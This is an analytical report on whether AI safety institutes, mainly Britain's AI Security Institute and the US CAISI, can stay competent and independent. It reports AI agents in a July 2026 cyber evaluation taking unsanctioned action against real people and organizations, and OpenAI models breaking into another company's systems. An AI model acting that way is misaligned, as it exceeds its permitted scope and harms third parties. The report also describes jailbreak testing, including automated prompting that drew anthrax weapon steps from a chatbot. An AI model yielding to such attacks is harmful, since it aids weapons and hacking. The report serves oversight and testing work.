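# Can rapidly built AI safety institutes stay technically competent and independent?

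## What AI safety institutes are and how to judge their competence and independence

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models for serious risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. It focuses mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Staff try to find out whether a model could help someone mount a cyber-attack or make a biological weapon, whether it can carry out long chains of actions on its own, and how easily a user can get around its safeguards. If the developer agrees, they do this before release, which is known as pre-deployment testing. The institutes also do research, help write technical standards and brief ministers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* explains the founding rationale, which was that governments cannot make effective policy on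 AI until they understand it better.

Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, around the time of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Japan followed in February 2024. By that October, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with such a body or something close to it: Britain, the United States, Japan, the European Union, Singapore, Canada and France. South Korea, Kenya and Australia joined these seven as the initial members of an international network, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. Germany decided to set up its own institute in June 2026. Some of these bodies have moved away from the word "safety" in their names. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in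 February 2025, the US center has changed its name twice, and the network dropped the word in December 2025, as Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*.

Araujo and colleagues group the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with three traits in common. They are technical bodies inside government, with researchers at their core. Their mandate is limited to the safety of advanced AI. They have no regulatory powers, so they cannot license a model, fine its developer or keep it off the market. Araujo and colleagues think this lack of powers has mostly been an advantage, because regulatory powers bring procedure and political fights, and a small group of experts moves faster without them. The EU's AI Office, which dates from early 2024, is the exception among the bodies of that period because it enforces a law as well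 as testing models.

### Industry staff, voluntary access and a fast start

Much of the argument about the institutes is about features missing from this list of traits. Governments set the institutes up within months, many of their experts came from AI companies, and their access to unreleased models depends mostly on the companies' permission.

One argument for hiring from industry is that few people outside the companies have trained a frontier model, and an examiner who hasn't may not know where to look. The UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, and the US center recruited Paul Christiano. Both had worked at OpenAI, and Araujo and colleagues count them among the most influential researchers in the field. A less obvious argument comes from *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a study of American bank regulators by the law professor Kwak (2014). An agency acting in good faith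 can still end up doing what industry wants if it depends on the firms for information and can't check it. On that view, industry hires protect an institute because they can tell when a company's account is implausible.

But they also bring friends, habits of thought and perhaps a job to go back to. The revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between a public body and the industry it oversees. Kwak cites 148 former employees of US financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010, and concludes that the regulators and the industry's representatives were the same people at different points in their careers.

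Voluntary access is access that a developer may refuse, limit or withdraw. Its defenders cite its results. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) credits trust between the UK institute and the companies for a level of pre-release access that no other independent body has achieved. That comparison leaves out the US center, which signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. German interest groups wanted an institute clearly distinct from the regulators because they thought developers would cooperate more readily with a body that can't punish them, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). But Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies cooperate partly because they expect harsher measures if they don't.

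The objection is that a company can end the arrangement whenever it likes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public if a company turns the UK institute away. This gives an institute a reason not to annoy the companies, even if none ever makes a threat. *Signals in the Noise* adds that closeness to industry reduces willingness to pursue tougher enforcement. The evidence on that point is thin and mixed. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters in 2026 that the government would consider compulsory testing if it seemed necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

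*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for private auditors with deep access to non-public information, partly so that safety does not depend on the state's expertise and agility. But private evaluators still have to secure access and often funding, whereas a state institute has its own budget. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public can read. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with privileges like those of employees, and disputes over publication began almost at once.

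Speed is easy to defend when the technology changes faster than legislatures do. The AI Security Institute says it is designed like a start-up, and Araujo and colleagues think the first wave of institutes gained from being small, full of experts and free of complicated procedure. Germany shows both what a government gains by moving quickly and what it postpones. Its National Security Council decided to set up an institute on 8 June 2026, and by early August a "nucleus" was already at work, drawing on the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency. Both are regulators, which fits poorly with the wish for an institute that companies would not see as one. Pralle and colleagues list the permanent legal form, the scope of the mandate, the freedom to spend and the location as still undecided. A body set up this way can start examining models within weeks, but it can lose its purpose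 just as quickly, because a minister can usually change it by announcement, the same way it was created.

These features also influence one another. A government in a hurry has no time to train its own experts or wait for a law that compels disclosure, so it hires people who already have the skill and relies on voluntary disclosure. This makes it hard to attribute an institute's success or failure to any one feature.

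### Capture, with and without a bargain

Critics fear regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that an industry acquires regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler later recommended inferring a policy's true purpose from who gains from it.

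Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that looking for who benefits from a rule makes capture far too easy to diagnose, because almost any rule benefits somebody. They argue that anyone who alleges capture must define the public interest specifically enough that evidence or argument could show the definition to be wrong. The accuser must also show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

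Carpenter and Moss apply the standard to a letter from 1892. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would take the railroads' view more as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records a prediction by someone with a stake in the outcome and does not show what the commission went on to do.

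They also think capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off with regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new agency. An AI safety institute could probably be subject to a good deal of industry influence and still leave the public better off, since a compromised tester may still find dangerous flaws. But a bad tester can also do harm that having no tester would not, if its involvement persuades people that someone has checked.

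The stricter test needs some adjustment before it can be applied to an institute. An institute makes no binding rules, so a company would have to influence other things, such as which tests it runs, how it words a finding or whether it keeps quiet. The public interest is also harder to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, an online economics publication, suggested that one way to define it is to look at the statutes a legislature has passed. That works tolerably for a nuclear regulator but helps much less with a body that began with a ministerial announcement rather than a statute.

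In what Kwak calls cultural capture, officials absorb the industry's outlook without any bargain or bribe, because they see its people as their own kind, look up to them, or move in the same social circles. Kwak draws on laboratory work for the first two causes. When experimenters sort strangers into arbitrary groups, people trust and reward members of their own group more. In another experiment, players labelled "stars" received better offers of money than the rest. The players believed the label was based on a trivia quiz, but it was effectively random. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff of the planned consumer finance agency. An executive mistook an employee of the bank's own regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee answered, "No, I'm one of you."

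The AI research community is small and very well paid, so all of this could plausibly happen to an institute. Kwak's contrasting example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), is more encouraging. Its recruits tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment and expect themselves to act on them. Someone who leaves an AI company to test models for danger, probably for less money, may resemble an EPA recruit more than a bank examiner.

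Looking at outcomes will rarely settle whether an institute has been captured. Kwak says that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy, and wrote in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), "I completely concede the identification problem." It is more practical to ask whether an institute has what it would need to resist capture, and whether it has ever resisted.

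### Independence from companies and from politicians

An institute is independent if it is free to choose what to examine, reach unwelcome findings and publish them. Both companies and ministers can threaten that freedom. It helps to consider the two threats separately because protecting an institute against one often weakens its protection against the other.

An agency funded by industry fees need not please the legislature every year, but it may have to please the companies that pay them. Kwak's worst offender among the bank regulators is the Office of Thrift Supervision, which seems to have courted fee-paying institutions by promising lax regulation. Tax funding removes that temptation but gives politicians control of the budget. Companies can then support the politicians, who press the agency on their behalf, so political dependence may turn out to be an indirect form of industry influence.

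Access involves a similar trade-off. If companies grant access partly to stay on good terms with the government, an institute that is more independent of ministers might get less of it.

### What an outsider can observe

Technical competence here means the ability to find what matters about a product without help, and to keep that ability as staff and technology change. The share of technical staff is the easiest thing to count but the weakest evidence, since an institute full of people with doctorates may still be behind the companies. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, the UK institute's own report on AI trends documents capabilities that exceed its evaluators' expertise. How long experts stay is more informative. An institute whose experts leave after eighteen months has to keep recruiting new ones, probably from the same few employers. The best evidence would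 be a record of findings that the developer had missed, because finding such things is the institute's job. But testers often report them to the developer in private, and the number depends on how much access the developer gave them and for how long.

To judge an institute's independence, an outsider can ask who funds it and whether the funder could withdraw the money after an awkward result. An outsider can also ask who can dismiss the head and on what grounds, and who decides on publication, in particular whether the developer can veto a report or only remove trade secrets. A record of publishing unwelcome findings is stronger evidence than these formal protections, because an institute may be too timid to use them, and a bold one can sometimes act independently without them. But a year without an embarrassing report may mean either that the models were safe or that someone decided not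 to publish the findings.

Another way to judge an institute's independence is to ask whom its findings displease. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that two leading open models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This finding may displease ministers who hoped for more time to prepare, but it probably does little harm to the institute's relations with the companies whose closed models it needs to see. A published report that a partner's new model had failed an important test would be much better evidence of independence.

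### Choosing older agencies for comparison

The AI institutes are too young to settle much by themselves. Older agencies have had time to fail, and sometimes to recover. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, made a systematic search for useful ones on behalf of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They scored US federal agencies on five measures:

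- intensiveness, from the number of words in an agency's regulations that imply a restriction;
- expertise, from the share of employees with a doctorate or higher qualification;
- enforcement against powerful companies, from large fines on members of the S&P 500 since 2000;
- risk assessment, from how often related terms appear in the regulations;
- attention to uncertainty, from a similar count of terms.

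A sixth measure, for rare catastrophes, gave no valid results and was dropped. The EPA ranked first with a normalized score of 1, followed by the Federal Reserve with 0.54. The average was 0.03. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (which supervises national banks), and the Federal Housing Finance Agency came next.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues offer the ranking as a list of suggestions and say it is not an endorsement of anyone. It would be a poor guide to independence. The Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Comptroller's office are all in the top four, and Kwak includes all three in an account of agencies that gave the financial industry what it wanted for most of two decades. None of the ranking's five measures covers where an agency's staff came from, how it gets its information or how quickly it had to start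 work.

Those differences call for a different set of cases. Five agencies make instructive comparisons, and two of them also score highly in the IAPS search. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, at the 98th percentile, inherited staff from a body that had promoted nuclear power. The Federal Aviation Administration, at the 96th, lets manufacturers' own employees carry out many of its checks. The other three are not among the high scorers. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and, like an AI safety institute, cannot regulate. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau both had to recruit quickly, but each had the backing of a new statute.

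These five agencies are not a random sample. They differ in staffing, access, speed and legal basis, which makes them useful to compare, but all are American and all are based on statutes. Some are well known because something went badly wrong, and disasters are better documented than competent work because they lead to inquiries and sworn testimony.

A handful of such cases can still test a claim. One clear counterexample would refute the claim that an agency that hires from industry cannot stay independent, or the claim that an agency set up in a hurry cannot be competent. A detailed history can also show how a safeguard failed, step by step. But the cases can't establish a rate. Saying that a third of agencies with voluntary access are captured, for example, would require knowing how many such agencies have existed and sampling them without regard to how they turned out. There are also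 too few cases to be sure how much any one feature contributed, even with a complete history of each. Four features that may each be present or absent make sixteen combinations, and the five older agencies plus the British, American and European AI bodies can fill at most eight of them.

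## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is the longest-running AI safety institute and one of the best funded. It was set up quickly, has hired staff from AI companies and depends on voluntary access, so it is a good first test of the critics' fears.

### From the Vaccine Taskforce to the institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced the institute's predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. Ministers later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and, at the Bletchley Park summit in November, turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Its original brief was to build up Britain's own AI capability as well as to make AI safe, but by the summit it worked mainly on safety.

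*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile reprinted in The Star, traces the idea of the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That is an awkward origin for a body that tests those companies' products, but Sunak explained its purpose by saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

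Ministers said they had modelled the AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, led that taskforce's small team of industry specialists and officials. The team reported to the prime minister and bought vaccines before anyone knew which ones would work. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, ahead of every other Western country. The AI taskforce also had a technology investor, Ian Hogarth, as chair, specialists from outside government and direct access to the prime minister's office.

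The comparison is weaker than it looks because Bingham's team was a customer. The drug companies wanted its money, and both sides wanted the product to work. A tester, by contrast, looks for faults that the maker may prefer to hear about privately or not at all.

The Vaccine Taskforce also shows that a government can lose the expertise it borrows. The taskforce did its job very well, but much of what its people knew left with them. Bingham left at the end of 2020, and in 2022 the government divided the remaining functions between the UK Health Security Agency and the Office for Life Sciences. Late that year Bingham told MPs that few people in Whitehall understood vaccines or how to deal with the industry, and that the country was poorly prepared for another pandemic.

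The AI taskforce avoided an early closure by becoming a permanent part of a government department. It has no statutory basis, but it has outlasted the premierships of Sunak and Keir Starmer and a change of governing party, and it has grown throughout. Some of the continuity comes from career officials. Nate Burnikell, now one of its two directors, was head of safety in the original taskforce, according to the official biography *Nate Burnikell*. He previously worked in the COVID-19 Taskforce run by Downing Street and the Cabinet Office, a different unit from Bingham's.

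### Money, staff and pay

The published budget figures seem to contradict one another, but they measure different things. The £100 million was the starting fund of 2023. The current budget is £66 million per financial year, by the AI Security Institute's own account. The £360 million in The Star can't be an annual sum, since it equals about five and a half years at that rate, so it is presumably a total over several years. (The US center will receive about $10 million in 2026.)

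The November 2026 Budget allocated £500 million to frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The institute may get only a small part of this. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, but these are shared and not part of its budget.

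The AI Security Institute's technical team had just passed 30 researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). By mid-2026 it had more than tripled, to over 100. The Star reports a total staff of roughly 100, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's count because the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper's figure may cover only technical staff, so the technical share of the workforce is uncertain.

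The institute's leaders in mid-2026 came from both industry and government. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

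The institute's salaries are high for the civil service but low for the AI industry. Its September 2026 advertisement *Misuse Red Team* lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000, the maximum for staff below the senior leaders. The top salary combines a base of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395. At that level, the employer also contributes about £21,600 to the pension, or 28.97% of base salary. The post is outside the government's normal pay framework for digital staff, which applies to most of Whitehall, and being outside it has helped the institute recruit specialists.

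Even so, many recruits turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and some described their time in government as a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. These recruits resemble the EPA's in their commitment, but the phrase "tour of duty" suggests that some don't plan to stay.

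The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page. Security vetting is more restrictive. The middle levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A recruit who is new to the country may therefore be able to test attacks on a chatbot within weeks but not read intelligence about who might misuse it.

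### Who runs it, and who has left

The institute has had at least three heads in about two years. Oliver Ilott was director at the end of its first year (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*), and Beaumont then led it in the interim. Henry de Zoete now directs the institute. Byrne (2026) addressed him as director on 7 September 2026 in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*. By the end of November he shared the title with Burnikell, and both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

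The scientific leadership has also changed. The careers page lists Irving as former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as former research director. Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons. She became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

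The departures of a handful of senior people don't show how often the other hundred leave. That rate matters more, as does the share of leavers who join companies whose models they tested. Leung's move, at least, wasn't from tester to developer. The turnover does show that the institute has to keep its reputation after losing the people who built it. It seems to have done so thus far, since some of its most demanding published tests date from late 2026.

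### Conflicts of interest

Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation looked likely to reach $900 billion. Even allowing for dilution, Hogarth gave up an enormous gain. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told the New York Times.

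The sale is better evidence about Hogarth than about the system, because an institute can't count on every chair to be so scrupulous. Employees are civil servants, so the Civil Service Code requires them to act objectively and impartially. The government can also delay or restrict a departing official's next job, under rules that apply most strictly to the most senior. For the institute's secondees and consultants, a continuing tie to another employer may matter more than any shares they own.

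Those rules do little about the politicians and advisers around the institute. Sunak, its founder, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs noted in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector as prime minister. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who chairs a government research funding agency, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026. The chair of the Commons science committee expressed concern about the appointment in a letter published by UK Parliament.

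Neither man tested models for the institute, and neither move is evidence that anyone softened a finding. But the institute depends on political supporters for its budget and its existence, so it would be in an awkward position if a company it had criticized employed the people ministers still call for advice.

### How voluntary access works

In a typical exercise, the developer gives the institute access to a model, and staff try to make it do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In one attempt that reporters watched in May 2026, four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The staff pass such results to the developer, who tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

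The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute does this work to inform governments about the risks and to help developers strengthen their products. The two aims are usually compatible, but they could conflict when a developer wants the help without the publicity.

The institute had little access to unreleased models at first, although companies had agreed in principle at the Bletchley summit to government testing. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet let the institute test their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close to doing so. The institute published its first results a month later, half a year after the summit, and they covered models that were already public.

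Two years later the institute's position looked much better. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which it kept from general release because of the model's hacking ability. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model, and it published findings six days after the announcement. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had also seen Anthropic's Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

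Developers still withhold a good deal from the institute. It describes its access to their development approaches as privileged, but The Star reports that its researchers get no information about how the leading models are trained and created. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods but withhold training data and techniques. In that case, staff could see that a model behaves badly but couldn't trace the behaviour to its cause, and they couldn't easily tell whether a fix removed the problem or taught the model to avoid one kind of test.

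The institute also keeps much of its own research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. It has good reason to, since published instructions for defeating a safeguard would help the people the safeguard is meant to stop. The New York Times likewise agreed not to name the chatbot in the anthrax test. But outsiders then can't tell which developer has the weakest protection, or whether a finding was withheld for safety or to spare a company embarrassment.

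### The interruption of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of US organizations without first giving it to the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. That can only be right if the count starts after early 2024, when the institute's access was poor. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that some in Britain feared only Washington would review frontier AI.

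A likely explanation emerged two weeks later. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that a senior official justified it by saying "Because they're American companies". Anthropic appeared to be complying, and had announced that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to the model. De Zoete publicly acknowledged that his staff did not have it.

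On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request (relayed in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Narayan, the AI minister, said that the institute would keep its pre-release access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

In this case the pressure came from a foreign government, and nothing suggests that the institute had offended anyone, so more tact towards Anthropic would not have prevented it. Most discussion of voluntary access is about a different risk, that a company will shut out a tester that has annoyed it.

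A British law compelling access might not have prevented it either. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and Parliament has limited reach over them. Britain could bar an untested model from its market, which is a real threat, but a company facing conflicting demands from London and Washington would probably obey the government that could harm it more. A statutory power would be more useful against a developer that chose on its own not to cooperate.

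### What the tests have found

By May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Davies's team bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. The institute's December 2025 trends report also found that every system's safeguards could be bypassed in some way, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*. But the time its staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to hours.

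A perfect record of breaking safeguards is only limited evidence of skill, because many people can break them. Academics in Italy, for example, used poetry to get a model to give bomb-related instructions. Finding vulnerabilities that developers have missed is harder. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's pre-deployment tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities, a figure from its parent department's annual report. The institute has also published new automated methods of attack, and safety non-profits in other countries have adopted its testing software. Other specialists can check this work, and they would have little reason to use bad software.

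The Mythos tests show how findings can reach the people who need them. Staff found the model substantially more capable at cyber offence than any they had tested. By 16 April the government had sent business leaders an open letter about the threat, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Without its own testers, the government would have had to rely on Anthropic's description of the model.

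The institute's most striking result so far is in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. This one imitated a company with hardened defences, and its designers had planted no way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

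The test conditions favoured the attacker. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. A real intruder would have to gain that access first, so the success rate is weaker evidence about outside attacks than it seems. The error suggests that the institute could have run the test more carefully. But the institute disclosed it alongside the result, and readers would have been unlikely to discover it otherwise.

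The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an earlier, more serious mistake. In July 2026, staff ran a cyber evaluation 122 times across several models, with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet. In ten of the runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. The institute published an account a week later.

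The team that spotted the transfers did its job, and the disclosure was quick, but the design of the test is harder to defend. A week before the discovery, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had reached the internet during a cyber evaluation and broken into another company's systems. That gave the testers, whose job is to anticipate such behaviour, good reason to check their own arrangements immediately.

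The institute can plainly do difficult, important work in cyber security and safeguard testing. It is harder to judge from its record whether it would contradict a developer. OpenAI had already given both Astra models its own "Critical" rating for cyber risk, and the December results supported that rating.

### Independence from ministers

The February 2025 name change shows how much control a minister has over the institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, announced it at the Munich Security Conference and explained it to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later. The institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also wrote that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models, and had set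 up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticized the move as part of a turn towards defence and national security, and warned that frontier models' own vulnerabilities make them risky in those fields. The practical change may have been smaller than the new name implied. Under Kyle's letter, the institute's remit still included the possibility that models themselves might become dangerous. The institute still researches human influence and societal resilience, and it later published a large study of how chatbots persuade people. For independence, though, the way the change was made matters more than its size, because a minister altered the remit by announcement, without a vote in Parliament.

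Publication can depend on politicians too. In November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from AI. Burnham asked them to publish the letter, and it appeared the same afternoon he called for international limits on AI. The warning may have been sound, but it also suited his argument. Publishing a warning he had wanted to keep private would have been a much better test of the institute's independence.

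Parliament's Business and Trade Committee has had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. In July 2026 it requested one to gather evidence for an inquiry into AI and work. On 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne, complained that the request had not been confirmed until that week, and that the proposed date fell in the party conference recess, when members would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote, and asked for a reply by 15 September.

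The delay may have been only poor scheduling in a summer when the institute had a security incident to handle. It still points to a weakness, which is that the institute's staff are civil servants, who by convention give evidence to committees on behalf of their minister. A statutory body with its own duty to report would have a more direct relationship with Parliament. The quarrel doesn't seem to have lowered the committee's opinion of the institute. In November the committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, called the institute's work "invaluable".

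### The law that has not arrived

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The first King's Speech after the election, which set out the government's legislative programme, made a vaguer commitment to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". No bill followed, and the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not mention one (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The campaign group ControlAI argues that the government, in its response to an AI action plan it had commissioned, also promised to make the institute a statutory body.

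In the meantime, ministers said little about whether the institute would get statutory powers. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to grant them, Clark (2025), in a written reply titled *AI Security Institute*, answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention the institute. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, made the same point that October when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions. Narayan went a little further in July 2026, telling Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the approach but that the institute already had pre-deployment access to recent frontier models, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

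The argument for regulating AI at the point of use is reasonable for most AI. Medical and financial regulators understand diagnostic software and automated lending better than a general AI inspector would. The argument is much weaker for the dangers that the institute studies. Someone who uses a chatbot to write malware isn't working in a regulated sector, and by the time they use it, it may be too late to change the model. Narayan's argument from existing access had some merit in July, but the White House's request weakened it within three months.

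Ministers also value cooperation for its own sake. In comments reported by Computer Weekly, Narayan described the aim as working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before a system is widely used. German interest groups made a similar case for a tester without powers to punish. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours a narrow law on frontier AI safety, argues in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that making the AI Security Institute a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted and independent technical body.

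That is an argument against making the institute a regulator, but Parliament could still pass a statute that guarantees the institute's existence, protects its right to publish and obliges developers to provide models, while another body decides on penalties. The institute would lose some of the flexibility that let it hire quickly and change its tests as models changed. Companies might also stop volunteering more than the law required.

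By autumn 2026 the government was moving towards some form of compulsion. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in October the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in the British framework. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

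Burnham promised on 30 November to pass the bill. The official summary that day covered essential services, data centres and the reporting of serious attacks within 24 hours, but left out the power to inspect AI companies. Burnham asked the developers for transparency and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

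## The US AI Safety Institute and its successors

The US center dates from the same month as the UK institute and does much the same work, but it has far less money and has faced much more political turmoil. In 2026 it went through two directors, paused some of its public reports on the administration's orders and changed its name for the second time.

### A testing office inside a standards agency

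The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, following an executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had signed the month before. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and technical standards. NIST was a natural place for it because the agency regulates almost nobody and companies have long worked with it on voluntary standards. But Congress had passed no statute creating the institute or giving it duties. The institute depended on Biden's order and the commerce secretary's decision, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

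The institute got its first access agreements in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that provided for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In return, the institute would suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. Such memoranda mostly record intentions, and a company that stopped cooperating would probably face no legal penalty. Still, the American and British institutes carried out a joint pre-deployment test before the end of the year.

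After the change of president, the institute narrowly escaped heavy cuts by DOGE, the new administration's cost-cutting team, and had no part in the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned new name, but on 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different one that dropped the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

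Testing continued much as before. The center evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely. Its other duties changed more. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's current statement of its tasks, makes it industry's main point of contact in the federal government and requires it to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The same small office therefore looks for dangers in American models and defends their makers abroad. These duties can conflict, though nobody has shown that this has affected a test result.

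The center's access to models improved under the new name. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported. Developers often provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements, all of them still voluntary, allowed testing in classified settings.

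### The events of 2026

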